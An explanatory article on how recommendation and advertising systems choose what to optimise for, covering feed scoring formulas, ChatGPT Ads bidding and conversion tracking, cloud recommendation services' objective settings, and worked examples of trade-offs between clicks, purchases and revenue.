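# Choosing what recommendation and advertising systems optimise for

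## What it means to choose an objective for a ranking system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as posts in a social feed, songs, videos or products in an online shop. Advertising systems do much the same with ads, and add an auction in which advertisers bid for the space. Both rank by a number, and somebody has to decide what that number represents, such as the chance of a click, the minutes a person will watch or the money they will spend. The system's objective is the quantity it maximises when it ranks items or bids for ad space.

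The platform, meaning the company that builds and runs the system, often sets the objective itself. Many platforms also let someone else choose it, usually from a short list.

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, write recommendation as a maximisation problem. A utility function f gives each pair of user and item a value, and the system recommends to user u the item i with the highest f(u, i), or the N highest items if there is room for a list. The formula doesn't specify f, so choosing an objective means choosing f. Early research systems used a predicted star rating, on the assumption that the items a person would rate highest are the most useful ones, but f can also include the provider's profit.

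### From a pool of items to a ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description of the design that most commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, deliberately loose search then cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Models predict how the person would respond to each candidate, a formula turns the predictions into a score, and the system sorts by score. Many systems then compare the items with one another to keep a single topic or source from filling the list.

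X, the social network once called Twitter, publishes code for its main feed, and the May 2026 version follows this pattern. Candidates come from accounts the person follows and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and muted accounts. A model then estimates the probability of 15 actions for each post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a block and a report. The score is

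score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

where a weight is a number setting how much one action counts against the others. Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

The weights alone can decide which post ranks higher. In Twitter's 2023 code release, according to figures relayed by CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. A second post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28 and ranks higher. If both actions had a weight of 1, the same predictions would give the first post 0.10 and the second 0.03, and the first would rank higher.

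Outsiders who read a published formula still can't be sure which posts it favours, because its probabilities come from a trained model. The researcher Gregor Wiedemann gives roughly this reason in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* when he cautions that X's newer code is less transparent than it may first appear.

Facebook's suggested posts go through the same stages. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists the predictions involved, including how long the person will look at a post, whether they will take a screenshot of it, and whether they will join a group.

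### Events, from view to purchase

Each of these predictions concerns an event, which is a recorded action that the system can count. Engagement means people's observed behaviour on a service, such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly as behaviours that occur during normal use of a platform and are "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. A common measure is dwell time, which is how long a person stays on an item after opening it.

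Early recommenders relied on users' ratings rather than their behaviour. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop the non-profit held in September 2020, describes how GroupLens, a 1990s system, asked readers of online discussion groups for single-keystroke ratings, and how Netflix asked for stars. Getting people to rate everything was hard, so designers began to use data on what people were already doing.

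Data on clicks and dwell time is plentiful, but its meaning is less certain. Both are proxies, measurable quantities that the system optimises in place of what someone wants. For example, if older people read more slowly than younger ones, as Stray and colleagues point out, a system that treats long reading as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied its older readers are.

Advertisers and shops care most about events further along. A conversion is an event that an advertiser has marked as wanted, usually a sign-up, a sales lead or a purchase. The common events fall into a rough order:

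view → click → sign-up → purchase

Each step requires more of the person than the one before, and fewer people take it. The steps are ordered by how rare they are, and individuals do not always follow that order. Someone can see an ad and buy a week later without clicking. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, a help page for businesses advertising in ChatGPT, describes a billing option under which the system optimises for such purchases too.

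### Who chooses, and from what

The chooser may be an advertiser, a business running a recommendation engine on its own site, or the end user, who sees the results.

An advertiser typically picks one outcome per campaign. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* lists views, clicks and conversions as the three possible objectives. An advertiser who picks conversions must also name a single event, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The choice affects how OpenAI prices the ads and which people its system targets, though an advertiser who picks conversions still pays for clicks or showings. A separate mechanism turns the chosen outcome into a bid in the ad auction.

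Businesses can choose from a similar menu. Google Cloud sells a recommendation service that online shops can optimise for click-through rate, conversion rate or revenue per session. "Conversion rate" here means the likelihood that a shopper adds the recommended item to the cart, whether or not they buy it. If a shop doesn't choose an objective, the service optimises for clicks in the "Others You May Like" panel and revenue in the "Frequently Bought Together" panel. According to AWS's *Optimizing a solution for an additional objective*, Amazon's cloud service always predicts what each person will interact with, but a business can add one numerical property of the items, such as price or video length, at low, medium or high emphasis.

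End users seldom get to choose a ranking system's objective. On the large platforms they can follow, mute and block, but they mostly cannot inspect or change the ranking priorities. One exception is MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky built by the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a settings panel where users set how much weight "engaging" gets relative to "constructive" when the system scores posts. A screenshot shows both at 0.50. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, far fewer than the large platforms.

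The people and businesses affected by a ranking can want different things from it. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives the example of a hotel booking site. A guest may want a cheap room near the centre, while each hotel owner wants to be shown to as many suitable guests as possible. The site earns commission, so it benefits when guests book slightly more expensive hotels. One ranking has to serve all of them, and whoever sets its objective has a large say in whose interests come first.

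### One shop, three rankings

Suppose a shop has three items to recommend and good predictions for a particular shopper.

| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of a purchase | Price | Expected revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | $20 | $0.20 |
| B | 6% | 2% | $15 | $0.30 |
| C | 4% | 1.5% | $60 | $0.90 |

Expected revenue is the chance of a purchase times the price, so C earns on average 0.015 × $60 = $0.90 each time the shop shows it. Ranking by clicks gives the order A, B, C, ranking by purchases gives B, C, A, and ranking by expected revenue gives C, B, A.

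Each item ranks first in one of the three cases, although the shopper, the goods and the predictions are the same throughout and only the choice of f differs. A thousand showings of A bring in about 100 clicks and $200, compared with 40 clicks and $900 for C. At a price of $20, C would only tie with B on revenue, and below that it would fall behind.

The example takes the probabilities as known, but a real system has to estimate them from past events, which is harder when those events are rare. To separate A's click rate from B's by two standard errors (a common rough threshold for ruling out chance), the shop would need to show each item about 370 times. Separating B's purchase rate from C's would take about 5,500 showings of each, fifteen times as many. Moving the objective from clicks towards purchases therefore ties it more closely to what the shop earns but gives the system less data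 to learn from. OpenAI advises advertisers to pick the event that best represents their goal and also to pick one with "enough signal", since very rare events make performance harder to evaluate. For a small advertiser, these two criteria can favour different events.

### Settings that leave the objective alone

Many controls that platforms offer look like a choice of objective but do something else. Knowing where in the pipeline a setting acts helps tell the two apart.

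Filters limit which items a system can rank. A shop can restrict a panel to one product category, and a person on X can mute a keyword, but the system ranks the remaining items by the same standard as before. Audiences limit which people may see an ad. In OpenAI's campaign form, advertisers set countries, devices and customer lists separately from the objective. An advertiser who shows ads only to people in Canada must still decide whether to seek their clicks or their purchases.

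Topic controls are harder to classify. Facebook's "Your Algorithm" lets people add or remove interests from a list the system draws up from their activity, and type a request for what they would like to see. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. This changes how posts are scored, but a person who adds gardening has told Facebook only what the posts should be about, not whether a good gardening post is one they click, one they watch to the end or one they are glad to have seen. The boundary between choosing topics and choosing an objective can blur, as in MySky, which puts a "politics" slider beside the "engaging" and "constructive" ones.

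Choosing an algorithm is also different from choosing an objective. A person who switches Instagram to its "following" feed, or a shop that replaces "Recommended for You" with "Buy it Again", adopts a whole system. The objective may be one part of that system, and it may not be stated.

Two of these services treat the objective as more basic than other settings. An advertiser in ChatGPT can change an existing campaign's budget or replace the members of its audience, but has to create a new campaign to change the objective. A shop using Google Cloud has to train a new model to change the objective, because the objective determines how the service builds the model.

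### Choosing as an alignment problem

In artificial intelligence research, value alignment is the problem of making a system's behaviour match the values of the party it acts for. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues applied this idea to recommenders in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021, first circulated in 2020). Their "recommender alignment problem" is to make recommendations match the goals of users, designers and society as a whole.

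Early systems that ranked items by the chance of a click encouraged clickbait, because they rewarded headlines that attracted attention regardless of the content behind them. Designers responded by using dwell time and similar measures, and later models trained on examples people had labelled as clickbait. The paper finds that many companies follow the same routine of noticing a problem, finding a way to measure it and adjusting the ranking. It criticises this approach as reactive and notes that a fix can cause new problems. Moving from clicks to time spent in an app, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The paper's proposed remedies include giving users more direct control over the values a system applies.

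In a 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues from universities, platforms and civil society point out that a ranking system needs some objective. A rule against promoting false news, for example, does not determine which true stories to show. Anyone who wants social media to stop optimising for engagement therefore has to say what it should optimise for instead.

When a ranking system offers a menu of objectives, whoever chooses from it partly decides what the system optimises for. The choice can be poor, the objective can be measured badly, or the system can pursue it badly.

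A choice of objective fails when the selected outcome is not what the chooser wants. Suppose the shop in the example wants profit, and makes $2 on each sale of C and $6 on each sale of B. Showing C then earns an average profit of 3 cents and showing B earns 12 cents, so ranking by revenue puts the wrong item first. The owner may have had no better option, since Google's list of three objectives does not include profit.

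Measurement fails when a system targets the right outcome but counts it inaccurately. For example, a broken tracking tag might miss purchases, or cart additions might be counted in place of sales. Counts can also become less reliable with use. Stray and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure's meaning changes once people know that consequential decisions depend on it, as when teachers teach to the test.

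A ranking system can fail to maximise the outcome it records because its predictions are poor or because the platform gives weight to goals of its own. The people who choose the objective have limited means of checking this. When OpenAI opened its ad business to outside partners, it let them help with budgets, bidding and creative work, while its own system "controls all delivery decisions".

All of these can look the same to the shop owner, as lower sales than hoped, but they need different fixes. Improving the tracking does not correct a badly chosen objective, and may make the problem worse, because the system then optimises for the wrong outcome more accurately.

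## How an advertiser's chosen outcome becomes a bid

When an app or web page has room for an ad, the platform usually runs an auction for that single showing, which advertisers call an impression. These auctions happen too quickly for anyone to bid by hand, so advertisers use automated bidding: they set a goal and some limits beforehand, and software works out a bid for each impression. Each bid depends on how likely the person seeing the ad is to take the action the advertiser chose as its goal.

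ChatGPT Ads is a useful example because it is a sizeable business and OpenAI documents most of the steps. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026, less than 200 days after launch, the product had tens of thousands of advertisers and annualised revenue of $1 billion. OpenAI changed the product several times that year, so a description from July can be wrong by November.

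### Picking an objective and an event

In late November 2026, the three objectives in ChatGPT Ads worked as follows:

| Objective | What the system seeks | What OpenAI charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Broad delivery | Every 1,000 impressions |
| Clicks | Clicks from people likely to engage | Each valid click |
| Conversions | One event, such as a purchase | Each valid click, or every 1,000 impressions |

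Advertisers must choose the event for a conversions campaign from OpenAI's standard list, which includes orders, sales leads and registrations. They can define and measure custom events, but can't optimise a campaign for them. A software company that cares about customers who still pay after three months would have to choose a standard event, such as registration, even if many people who register never pay. Switching to orders later would require a new campaign, as would changing the objective.

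The next setting is the bid. *ChatGPT Conversion Campaigns* describes how the marketer Jon Loomer set up one of these campaigns in mid-2026. He chose a registration as the event, then entered the most he would bid for a conversion. For a clicks campaign, he would have entered a maximum price per click instead.

### How the platform learns of a purchase

Most purchases happen on the advertiser's own website, so the platform depends on the advertiser to report them through conversion tracking. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes two methods. A pixel is code on the advertiser's site that runs in the visitor's browser and reports what the visitor does. The Conversions API lets the advertiser's server send the same information directly to OpenAI.

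Suppose someone clicks an ad for running shoes. OpenAI adds a click reference, a string of characters, to the web address of the page that opens. The pixel saves the string in a cookie, a small file that the browser keeps for that site. When the person comes back two days later and buys the shoes, the pixel reports an order, and OpenAI uses the saved string to connect the order to the click. If the shop's server also reports the order, both reports should carry the same event ID so that OpenAI counts the sale only once.

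If the click reference is missing, for example because the person deleted their cookies, the shop can send hashed contact details, such as an email address. Hashing turns the same address into the same code every time, and the code is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can look for a match without receiving the address itself. If there is still no match, OpenAI may use patterns in other conversions to estimate how many of the unmatched sales followed an ad. An advertiser's reported total can therefore include some sales that OpenAI inferred.

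OpenAI also ignores sales that happen too long after the click, and the rules for crediting a sale to an ad (attribution) cause other problems.

The bidding system and the advertiser's results page both use the reports, so gaps in them can distort both. If the pixel fails in one web browser, the results page undercounts sales. The system may also predict that people who use that browser rarely buy, and lower its bids for them, although they buy as often as anyone else.

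### From a prediction to a value

With enough past events, a model can estimate how likely a new impression is to lead to the event the advertiser chose. ChatGPT's system uses the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about relevant topics, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If the person has allowed personalised ads, it also uses some information from their wider use of ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the person wants over several turns of a conversation and runs the auctions.

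The system then multiplies:

value of an impression = bid per event × P(event | impression)

where P(event | impression) is the predicted chance that showing the ad once leads to the event. Meta's *Bidding Overview*, a guide for software developers, calls the result of a similar calculation the "effective bid". An advertiser never types this number in. It varies from one impression to the next while the bid per event stays the same.

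Suppose two people might see the shoe ad. Person 1 clicks on 5% of similar ads, but only 0.2% of those clicks lead to a purchase. Person 2 clicks on 1%, and 4% of those clicks lead to a purchase. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance of a purchase per impression, which is 0.01% for person 1 and 0.04% for person 2. These chances are so small that it is easier to think about 1,000 impressions to people like each of them.

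| Per 1,000 impressions | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 50 | 10 |
| Expected purchases | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value with a $1 bid per click | $50 | $10 |
| Value with a $50 bid per purchase | $5 | $20 |

An advertiser who bids for clicks values person 1 five times as highly as person 2, but one who bids for purchases values person 2 four times as highly as person 1.

The size of the bid doesn't affect this order. Raising the click bid from $1 to $5 turns $50 and $10 into $250 and $50, so person 1 is still worth five times as much as person 2. A shop with many visitors but few buyers might win more auctions for people like person 2 by bidding more per click, but it would still value person 1 more highly unless it changed the event it bids on.

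The purchase bid also implies a different click bid for each person. A click from person 1 is worth $50 × 0.2% = $0.10, and a click from person 2 is worth $50 × 4% = $2.00. In a clicks campaign with a single price, the advertiser bids the same for both. The prices in the example are fairly low for ChatGPT, where OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. At those prices, a shop that can afford $50 per purchase needs 6% to 10% of its clicks to lead to a purchase.

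### The auction and the quality term

Suppose the strongest rival ad is worth $12 per 1,000 impressions for both people, and the highest value wins. With the click bid, the shoe ad wins the auction for person 1 ($50 against $12) and loses the auction for person 2 ($10 against $12). With the purchase bid, it loses the auction for person 1 and wins the auction for person 2.

ChatGPT Ads uses a "second-price" auction, in which the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up. The shop therefore pays about $12 per 1,000 impressions under either bid. Under the click bid, $12 buys 50 clicks at 24 cents each, far less than the $1 the shop was prepared to pay. Those clicks produce an average of 0.1 purchases, so each purchase costs $120. Under the purchase bid, $12 buys 10 clicks at $1.20 each, and each purchase costs $30. If the shop judged its campaigns by cost per click, it would keep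 the one with the click bid, even though each purchase costs four times as much.

Second-price auctions also explain why Meta advises advertisers to bid their true value, the most they would willingly pay for the result. Bidding less doesn't lower what they pay in the auctions they still win, and it loses them some auctions that were worth winning. Bidding more wins them some auctions at a price above their true value.

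Platforms don't rank ads on bids and predictions alone. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, several of whom work at Meta, describe an auction won by the ad with the highest total value. That total combines the bid, the predicted chance of the advertiser's outcome, and quality as users perceive it, which Meta's models judge from past feedback and from whether the content is appropriate. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a software vendor's guide, writes the sum out roughly as

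total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

where the estimated action rate is the P(event | impression) of the earlier formula. The quality term brings in the person who has to look at the ad. An ad can be profitable for the advertiser and still annoy most of those who see it, and without this term the annoyance would count for nothing in the auction.

Suppose people often hide the shoe ad, and the platform counts this as minus $10 per 1,000 impressions. The ad's total for person 2 falls from $20 to $10, and it loses to the rival at $12. The shop could still win by raising its purchase bid to $60, which would bring the ad's total to $24 − $10 = $14. When the platform adds or subtracts a dollar amount for quality, that amount works like a surcharge on annoying ads, and an advertiser can offset it with a high enough bid.

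OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted", which suggests that it multiplies bids by a relevance score instead of adding one, though it hasn't published the formula. A multiplier is harder to overcome by bidding more, because the penalty grows with the bid. If it halved the shoe ad's $20 to $10, a $60 bid would only tie with the rival at $12.

An advertiser with a limited budget may not want to win every auction it can, because a better one may come later. In *Optimal Delivery with Budget Constraint in E-Commerce Advertising*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replayed recorded auctions for nearly 100,000 campaigns at the Chinese retail group Alibaba. They kept the bids the same and changed which auctions each ad entered. Compared with letting every ad compete until its money ran out, choosing auctions to maximise clicks raised total clicks by 29%, and choosing them to maximise conversions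 raised total conversions by 40%.

In the conversions test, 46% of campaigns got more conversions than before and 35% got fewer, because when one campaign wins an auction, its competitors lose it. Alibaba's revenue fell by about 6%. The researchers also tested a compromise that maximised revenue while requiring minimum gains in clicks for some campaigns and in conversions for the rest. Revenue then rose by about 6%, but total conversions rose by only 18%. These results are simulated and rely on predicted clicks and purchases, so live gains could well be smaller.

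### Objective, billing unit and bid limit

An advertiser decides what outcome the system should optimise for, what to pay for, and how much a result may cost. These decisions are easy to confuse because the same industry abbreviation can refer to any of them. "CPC", or cost per click, can mean that a campaign is optimised for clicks, that the advertiser is charged for each click, or that there is a limit on the price of a click.

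Meta's software for advertisers has separate fields for the optimisation goal, the billing event and the bid. Meta gives the example of two sets of ads in a campaign to promote an app, both billed by impression with a bid of $10. The first set is optimised for reach, which means showing the ad to many different people, and the $10 buys about 1,000 daily unique views. The second is optimised for app installs, and the $10 buys about one install.

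The campaign's stated "objective" is app installs in both cases, so at Meta the optimisation goal, rather than the objective, determines what the system maximises. The objective determines even less in Google Ads, where it mainly guides the advertiser to suitable features. Advertisers set the bidding strategy there in a separate step, and some campaigns need no objective.

The billing unit determines who loses money when a prediction is wrong. Suppose the system predicts that 4% of person 2's clicks will end in a purchase, but only 2% do. It bids up to $2 per click, and a sale takes 50 clicks on average, so the shop may pay as much as $100 for a purchase it valued at $50. The platform still gets paid for every click. If the platform charged per purchase, it would collect $50 and bear the loss itself. Billing by impression moves more of the risk to the advertiser, who then also loses money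 when fewer people click than predicted.

Platforms rarely offer to charge per purchase. OpenAI doesn't, and under Meta's *Billing Events*, advertisers seeking conversions on their websites can pay only for impressions, while those seeking link clicks can pay for either clicks or impressions. A likely reason is that platforms can count clicks and impressions themselves but rely on advertisers to report most purchases. A shop that paid per purchase would save money whenever it failed to report one.

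At OpenAI, the billing unit and the objective aren't fully separate. With click billing, the system seeks conversions that follow a click. With impression billing, it also seeks conversions by people who saw the ad and never clicked. The chance of a purchase then has two parts:

P(purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase | click) + P(no click) × P(purchase | no click)

If 0.02% of the people like person 2 who don't click buy anyway, the second part adds about 0.2 purchases per 1,000 impressions to the original 0.4. At a $50 bid, 1,000 impressions are then worth about $30 instead of $20. OpenAI tells advertisers that choosing click billing will lower their conversions. Part of that drop would occur because impression billing counts more kinds of purchase, some of which might have happened without the ad.

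An advertiser can limit bids with a cap, which is a ceiling on each bid, or a target, which is an average that the system tries to meet over many auctions by bidding higher in some and lower in others. Meta's equivalents are a bid cap, which limits the actual bid, and a cost cap, which limits the average cost per event. An advertiser can also set no limit other than the budget. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* describes this as the preselected option for eligible new ad groups.

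A cap and a target can lead to different purchases even when both are set to the same amount. Suppose each sale is worth $50 to a shop before advertising costs, and the shop could get two sales at $30 each and another at $60. With a $50 cap, it buys the two cheaper sales and gains $100 − $60 = $40. With a $50 target, the system can buy all three for $120, since the average is only $40, and the shop gains $150 − $120 = $30. The campaign beats its target, but the shop gains $10 less than with the cap because the third sale cost $10 more than it was worth. A lower target would prevent this, but the shop can't tell from an average how much its most expensive sale cost.

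### How bidding for conversions developed

In June 2007, Google was inviting advertisers to test "pay-per-action" ads, where they paid only when a visitor completed an action the advertiser had defined, such as a sale or a page view (Google, 2007). To qualify, an advertiser needed more than 500 conversions from its other campaigns in the previous 30 days.

That September, Google's *New CPA bidding product available* (2007) introduced the Conversion Optimizer. The advertiser set the most it would pay for a conversion (CPA stands for cost per acquisition, or cost per action), and Google computed a new click bid for every auction. The advertiser still paid per click, and Google warned that costs could exceed the advertiser's limit if fewer people bought than it had predicted. According to Search Engine Watch's *Boost PPC Performance With Google Conversion Optimizer*, the new tool replaced pay-per-action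 in early 2008. ChatGPT Ads adopted the same arrangement of bidding for purchases and paying for clicks in 2026, nearly two decades later.

The Conversion Optimizer at first required 300 conversions in 30 days. By May 2010, when Google's *Target CPA Bidding* (2010) added the option of an average target, the minimum was 15. A conversion rate based on 300 conversions has a standard error of roughly 6% of its value, compared with roughly 26% for one based on 15. Google must either have accepted much noisier predictions or found other data to support them. A small advertiser can just about meet the lower minimum. At OpenAI's minimum US budget of $25 a day, a shop that pays $50 per purchase gets 15 purchases in 30 days.

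Facebook took a similar course. It first offered pricing per action only for likes, offer claims and link clicks, which it could record itself, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Rolls Out CPA Bidding For Hard Core Direct Marketers*. For purchases on other companies' websites, it used tracking. The Drum's *Facebook launches conversion tracking tool* (2013) reports that Facebook launched a system worldwide that January that measured registrations and checkouts and delivered ads to the people most likely to complete them. Facebook called the bidding method "optimized CPM", CPM being the price of 1,000 impressions. Jon Loomer's *Facebook Ads Bidding Changes* explains a later change that separated what an advertiser optimises for from what it pays for.

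Google reported in 2010 that advertisers using the Conversion Optimizer got, on average, 21% more conversions at a 14% lower cost each. Facebook reported a 40% lower cost per conversion than with ordinary click bidding, according to MarTech's *Track On*. These are the sellers' own averages, and they don't measure how many of the purchases the ads caused. The lower costs are consistent with the two-person example, since a system that optimises for purchases should find them more cheaply than one that optimises for clicks.

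OpenAI went through many of the same stages within a year. At first it sold ChatGPT ads only by the impression. It added click bidding on 5 May 2026, soon after launching its pixel and Conversions API. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Manager Budget Changes, New Features, API & Ad Formats* (2026) reports that the conversions objective followed in July with click billing. By mid-August, OpenAI's help page also described impression billing.

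From 9 November, OpenAI replaced maximum bids with average targets in new click and conversion campaigns, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026). Existing campaigns could keep their maximum bids until 1 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to retire them. OpenAI also warned that a target set too low could leave part of the budget unspent. Google added average targets in 2010 but let advertisers keep maximum bids if they preferred them. Under OpenAI's plan, a shop that would never knowingly pay $60 for a $50 sale will have to express that limit as an average.

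## How a business sets the objective of its recommendation engine

A shop that recommends products on its own site can decide what the ranking should favour, because it owns the space and doesn't have to win it in an auction. Many shops and media services rent the software from a cloud company, which lets them choose the objective in a setting. Google trains a model for the single outcome the business picks, while Amazon adds the business's goal to a general prediction of what people will interact with.

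### Training a model for one outcome

Google has renamed its service for shops several times, which makes older instructions hard to follow. According to Google Cloud's *AI Commerce Search release notes*, Vertex AI Search for commerce became AI Commerce Search on 29 June 2026, within a suite called Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience. The choice of objective depends on the type of recommendation panel:

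| Panel | Default objective | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Others You May Like | Click-through rate | Conversion rate, revenue per session |
| Recommended for You | Click-through rate | Conversion rate, revenue per session |
| On-sale | Click-through rate | Conversion rate |
| Frequently Bought Together | Revenue per session | None |
| Buy it Again | None stated | None |

Two of these names can mislead. "Conversion rate" counts cart additions, not sales, and the meaning of "revenue per session" varies by panel. In "Others You May Like" and "Recommended for You", Google Cloud combines clicks, conversions and prices to favour items that cost more and are more likely to sell. In "Frequently Bought Together", it favours items that shoppers are likely to add to the cart, because fuller carts bring in more revenue. Google's description of this panel doesn't mention price, so the "revenue" setting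 here is close to what Google calls conversion rate elsewhere. If a camera shop's customers are equally likely to add a $200 lens or a $5 cable, the panel may not favour the lens.

The data a shop sends can also limit which objectives it can choose. BigCommerce, whose software runs online shops, has a trial link to Google's service that reports product page views but not cart additions. Until that changes, its shops can train "Others You May Like" only for clicks, according to BigCommerce's *Machine Learning Models and Training*.

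Google sells another model that selects and orders the panels on a page. It has its own objective, either click-through rate or conversion rate. A home page could therefore contain panels filled by models trained for revenue and arranged by a model trained for clicks.

How much the choice of objective matters depends on whether people buy the items they click. Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, tested this at Digitec Galaxus, the Swiss online retailer where they work. They built three models for the panel of similar items on each product page. The models had the same design and the same kinds of input, but one learned from clicks, one from cart additions and one from orders. For 12 days in spring 2025, the shop split its visitors between these models and a simpler version that sorted products by how closely past browsing linked them. Each group saw the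 panel about 1.8 million times.

Compared with the simpler version, the model trained on orders raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks. It also got slightly fewer clicks. The multiple of five is unreliable because the click model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and dividing by such an uncertain number can give almost any result. There is firmer evidence that the order and cart models both led to significantly higher sales than the click model. Of the three, the cart model is closest to Google's conversion objective.

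The click model didn't even raise clicks. The researchers' explanation is that the simpler version already captured what people tend to click.

Weiss and colleagues gave each model 3 million examples, so the click model didn't benefit from clicks being more common than orders. In earlier tests at the same company, extra click data hadn't improved the click model. But Galaxus sells more than 25 million products, and the order model's training data included about 470,000 cases in which someone bought a recommended item. A small shop might not collect that many in years, and Weiss and colleagues accept that such a shop may have to give more weight to the amount of data it has.

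Google Cloud's revenue figures can mislead a shop that runs its own comparison, because they count the whole order, including shipping and tax, whenever the shopper selected at least one of its products from a recommendation or search result. If someone picks a recommended $10 cable and buys it with a $900 laptop they had already chosen, the figure rises by at least $910. A shop can avoid this problem by splitting visitors at random, as Galaxus did, and comparing everything each group spends.

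### Adding a property of the items to relevance

Amazon Personalize has kept its name since its general release in 2019. It is not on AWS's *Services in Sunset*, a list of services due to close that includes those announced on 29 September 2026. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reproduces the list of services closed to new customers in early July, and Personalize is not on that list either.

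Personalize ranks items by relevance, meaning how likely a person is to interact with them. AWS introduced the option of an additional objective as a preview in May 2021, according to its *Document history for Amazon Personalize*. To use it, the business chooses a column in its catalogue and an emphasis level. At "low" the column counts for less than relevance, at "medium" they count equally, and at "high" the column counts for more. At "off" only relevance counts. As with Google's service, the business makes this choice before training.

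The business supplies the column, so it can use quantities that aren't on Google's menu, such as profit margin. But revenue depends on whether anyone buys an item as well as on the value in its column. AWS warns that recommending only expensive items could reduce engagement and conversions.

Personalize rescales the column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, according to AWS's *Optimize personalized recommendations for a business metric of your choice*. One extreme value can therefore push all the others close together. In a catalogue priced from $10 to $100, the $10 item gets a 0 and the $100 item gets a 1. If the shop adds an item at $10,000, the $100 item drops to about 0.009, and the system can barely distinguish it from the $10 item. A shop could prevent this by capping the prices it puts in the column.

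The additional objective works only with two of Personalize's older model templates, which Amazon calls recipes. AWS's *User-Personalization recipe* advises customers to use the newer version of one of them, but AWS's *User-Personalization-v2 recipe* doesn't list the additional objective among its features. Since April 2025, the newer recipes have instead let businesses give different weights to different types of event. AWS's *Optimizing a solution with events configuration* gives an example in which a purchase has a weight of 0.3 and a click 0.1. Only the ratio between the weights matters. A video service can also set a threshold so that the model learns only from views in which someone watched at least half of a video.

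Giving a purchase three times the weight of a click may do little to favour purchases if clicks are far more common. Amazon scores the trained model by giving 1.5 points for each correctly predicted purchase and 0.5 for each correctly predicted click, before adjusting for position in the list. If a shop records 50 clicks for every purchase, clicks account for 25 of every 26.5 available points, or about 94%, so a model could score well by predicting little besides clicks.

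### Weighted sums and the trade-off curve

AWS describes its emphasis levels in words. A simple formula that behaves in a similar way is

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × business value

where relevance and business value both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on business value. Setting w to 0 corresponds to "off", and 0.5 to "medium". A score of this kind is a weighted sum. Amazon's actual calculation may be different, but the formula is enough to show what can go wrong.

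Suppose a furniture shop uses price as the business value, and its prices run from almost nothing to $1,000. A $100 lamp has a 4% chance of selling each time the shop shows it, and a $1,000 sofa has a 0.1% chance, so the lamp earns an average of $4 per showing and the sofa $1. If the lamp's relevance is 1, the sofa's is 0.025, and their business values are 0.1 and 1. With a weight w of 0.6 on business value, the lamp scores 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and the sofa scores 0.01 + 0.6 = 0.61. The sofa ranks higher although it earns a quarter as much. Because the weighted sum adds price to relevance, it can rank an expensive item first even if nobody wants it, whereas expected revenue multiplies price by the chance of a sale and would give that item a score of zero.

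It is hard to say in the abstract whether w should be 0.3 or 0.6, so a business can instead plot different rankings on a graph of relevance against business value. A ranking is Pareto-efficient if no other available ranking does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. The efficient rankings form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. A business whose ranking falls short of the curve can improve one objective without worsening the other. Jannach cites research on music playlists in which making the songs fit together better also made the recommendations more accurate in some cases.

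A weighted sum of relevance and profit cannot reach some points on the trade-off curve, whatever the weight. Suppose a shopper is looking at a camera and the shop can recommend one more product. A memory card is highly relevant but earns almost no profit, a luxury watch is very profitable but barely relevant, and a camera bag does moderately well on both.

| Product | Relevance | Profit | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 |
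|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Camera bag | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Watch | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The bag is Pareto-efficient because the card is less profitable and the watch is less relevant. But the bag never ranks first, because its score is always 0.4 and at every weight either the card or the watch scores at least 0.5. On the graph, the bag lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum can never rank such an option first. If the bag scored 0.6 on both measures, it would lie above the line and rank first at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

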